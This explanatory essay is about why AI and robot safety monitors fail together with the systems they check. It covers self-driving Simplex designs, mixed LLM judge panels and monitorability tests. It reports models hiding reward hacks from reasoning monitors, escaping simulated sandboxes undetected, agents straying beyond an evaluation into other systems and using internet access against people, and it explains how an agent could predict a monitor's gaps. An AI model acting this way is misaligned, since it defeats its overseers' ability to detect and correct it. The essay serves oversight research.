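Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe and the monitor misses 5% of those, whatever caused them. Then 0.05% of all actions are unsafe and get through. Now suppose that 30% of the unsafe actions come from a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a forged document that both of them read. The monitor misses all of these and 5% of the rest, so the share that gets through is

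0.01 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.335%

This is nearly seven times as many. A second monitor with the same blind spot hardly helps, even if its other errors are independent of the first one's:

| Unsafe actions that get through, per million actions | No shared cause | 30% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One monitor | 500 | 3,350 |
| Two monitors | 25 | About 3,020 |

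Developers can easily overlook the problem if they test the monitor on dangerous actions they invented. The monitor would miss 5% of those actions but 33.5% of the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases of overreach, which is a better kind of test in this respect, although the sample is small.

### When the car and its monitor miss the same obstacle

If a Simplex monitor in a self-driving car gets its list of obstacles from the planner's neural network, the same error can make both miss an obstacle, as a missing sonar echo could on Brooks's robot Allen. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the car failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the Uber crash in Tempe. A monitor that compared the planned route with the network's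 list of obstacles would have found nothing wrong in the other three.

Running a second copy of the network would protect against a broken computer, but both copies would miss the same truck. Perception Simplex therefore adds an older kind of detector that groups laser-scanner points by their geometry, without machine learning. It processes a scan of nearly 170,000 points in about 40 milliseconds on a single processor core.

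This detector detects only whether an object is present. To avoid a collision, a car has to stay out of the space that obstacles occupy, and that space is the same whether the software labels an obstacle a bicycle or a vehicle. A detector without classes cannot lose an object's history when the object is reclassified, as Uber's software did, but it also cannot use the object's class to predict where it will go.

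Bansal and colleagues could work out in advance what the simple detector is bound to find. In the simplest form of their rule, it always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. With made-up values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 m, the detector is certain to find an object half a metre tall from 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 53 mph, if we ignore the time it takes to react. For an object 20 cm tall, the distance shrinks to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 26 mph. A road authority could therefore set a minimum height for objects on the road and calculate a top speed from it. Nobody could derive a comparable rule for the neural network.

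If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the network missed and the car might hit, the safety layer overrides the network and stops the car.

### Letting the safety layer use the network's output

The simple detector does not recognise lanes, so a car parked in the next lane can make the vehicle stop. The network does recognise them, but safety standards forbid a safety layer from relying on the output of software that nobody can verify. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue for a limited exception that lets the safety layer take lane boundaries from the network. Their safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

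They tested this in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, ten times for each arrangement:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

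No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. The protected cars never finished the route when the obstacle was in their own lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. The newer design also addresses this problem by letting the safety layer send the obstacle's position to the planner before braking, so that the planner can propose a way round. The driving network could not take this information as input, so the team tested the idea with another planner in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

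Under the exception, the safety layer may use an output of the network only if that output and the network's obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither depends on the other. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that using an earlier stage that the obstacle detection relies on would break the guarantee, because a fault there could reach both detectors.

Lane detection passes this test, but passing doesn't rule out a shared failure, because two outputs can depend on the same earlier stage without either feeding the other. Here a single network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so low sun might spoil both at once.

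The paper has formulas for that case. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the lane estimate is bad and an obstacle has been missed. The bad lane estimate alone has a 20% chance of causing an unsafe command, the missed obstacle has a 90% chance of causing one, and the bad lane estimate has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. An unsafe command then gets through with a probability of 92% for the network alone, 20% for Perception Simplex and 56% for Synergistic Simplex. The risk can therefore be more than "marginally higher", the paper's description. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the two failures coincide, which the tests did not measure.

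Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. The safety layer and the network share the laser scanner, so a fault in it could stop both from detecting obstacles. The guarantee also doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as happened in the Tempe crash, one of the four crashes that motivated the work.

### Language models that judge language models

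The typical monitor for a frontier software agent is now another frontier AI agent, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. There is no simple geometric detector to fall back on, because the monitor usually has to judge what a command means. The agent and its monitor may have learned from much of the same text and may come from the same company.

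In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) give the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups that are still being made, and deletes the contents, which were the only copies that could restore the database. The command was correctly written and the agent had permission to run it, so only a judgement about what "active" meant could have prevented the loss. A second copy of the same model could easily read the word the same way.

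The value of a second judge depends on how strongly its errors go together with the first one's. If each is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong in

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

of cases. With *p* = 10%, that is 1% if their errors are unrelated, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1, when the second judge adds nothing. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint error, to 1.9%. Engineers met this problem long before language models. He and Yu cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that versions of a program written by separate teams can still fail together.

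Their proposal is to have a mixed panel vote on each change to a company's cloud systems:

1. The agent submits the exact change it wants, with a record of what it read and why it wants the change.
2. Software estimates how much damage the change could do and picks two, four or seven judges accordingly. They run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. The software leaves out any judge whose past errors match another's too closely.
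3. Each judge studies the proposal without network access or any power to change the system, and then votes.
4. The software weights the votes by each judge's record. Riskier changes need more support, and a confident rejection from a critical role is a veto.
5. A separate program checks the signed votes and makes the change. Nothing else in the system can do so.

He and Yu tested the panel on scenarios involving servers, databases and access rights. The results below come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, each tried five times:

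| Who checked the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel made up of copies of one model did no better than an agent reviewing its own proposal. That comparison is not quite fair, because the panel used a compact model and the agent may have been a stronger one. But He and Yu also simulated panels with different degrees of correlation, and they got the same 21.0% for a one-model panel with fully correlated errors. Several copies of this model seem to have worked about as well as one. Correlated errors also weakened the mixed panel, whose unsafe approvals in the simulation rose from 0.1% with unrelated errors to 8.4% with fully correlated ones.

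Using different models explains only part of the mixed panel's success. When the judges had generic instructions instead of specialized roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. The roles also fit the test suspiciously well. For example, one judge is a backup reviewer, and one of the dangers in the scenarios is deleting the last usable backup. The system's developers, He and Yu, wrote the scenarios from templates, so a real company would probably meet dangers for which the panel has no specialist. All the judges also read the same record of evidence, so a missing fact could mislead them all.

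So 0.3% is probably too optimistic for real use, though a mixed panel still looks much better than several copies of one model. The median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, which is short for a change to a database.

### A planner trained against its monitor

All these shared failures are accidents. Sonar misses a wall that happens to stand at the wrong angle, and the planners in the classical robot designs had no model of the monitor above them. A language model can have one, since it can read about monitoring methods and may be able to predict what a monitor will flag.

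Suppose there are 20 ways to carry out some forbidden action and the monitor recognises 19 of them. An agent that picks one at random gets through 5% of the time, but an agent that can predict which one the monitor misses gets through every time. A miss rate measured on unintentional mistakes therefore doesn't predict how often the monitor will miss an agent that can anticipate its gaps.

Training can have a similar effect without any planning by the model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and training rewards both.

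Google found an example in one of its own training runs, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been affecting the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the company's approach to the model's safety, and the figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. Over the run:

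- words associated with such hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a big improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the true number of hacks did rise by 26%, hacks that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as common.

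This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run. In response, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps the text more useful to a monitor but means developers have to leave some plainly bad reasoning uncorrected.

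Removing the penalty does not guarantee that the reasoning is reliable. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

### What the British tests found

AISI tests new models before their release, partly for *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and expected oversight to become harder unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitors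 depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports a test of how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is less useful if the model can do that much without writing anything.

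In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to do this, and AISI has no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

In the third test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. An unnamed company's newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, reached 32%.

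It is unclear how much of the increase comes from models anticipating the monitor. A more capable model may just find a shorter way out, with fewer suspicious-looking steps. Either way, an unchanged monitor works less well against a better planner. Robot monitors have a partly similar problem, since a faster car needs more warning. But engineers can put the new speed into the stopping-distance formula, whereas nobody has a formula for how much a monitor's miss rate will rise with the next language model.

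AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Limits that do not judge the agent

One response is to rely less on the monitor's judgement and more on limits such as withheld passwords and network isolation, which work no matter how well an agent can predict the monitor. Such limits can also stop unsafe actions in the monitor's blind spot. If they made half of all unsafe actions impossible, whatever the cause, the share that gets through in the example at the start of this section would fall from 0.335% to about 0.17%. Perfecting the monitor everywhere outside its blind spot would only reduce that share to 0.30%.

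AI companies tightened such limits after several incidents in 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents went beyond an evaluation and into another company's systems. Verma (2026) objects in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see. This goes too far as a criticism of passwords and network barriers, since an agent without the password is locked out whether or not anyone is watching. But Verma is right that containment leaves a gap, because an agent needs some access to do its job.

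AISI gave agents internet access to test their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a few runs, the agents used that access against real people. Withholding access would have prevented this but also changed what the test measured. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, then restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

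An ordinary office agent has the same gap on a smaller scale. If its job is to email customers, it can send one customer's details to another using only the access it is supposed to have. A limit of 50 emails an hour would reduce the damage, but some component still has to check what each email contains.

A barrier is also software, and it may be badly configured. The sandbox behind the 45% figure was the weakest that AISI simulated, but the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore keep more agents in and force the others to do things that a monitor can recognise. If an agent that is supposed to be reconciling invoices keeps trying to open a network connection, its developers have a reason to check its other work, including the payments that the monitor approved, even if every attempt fails.
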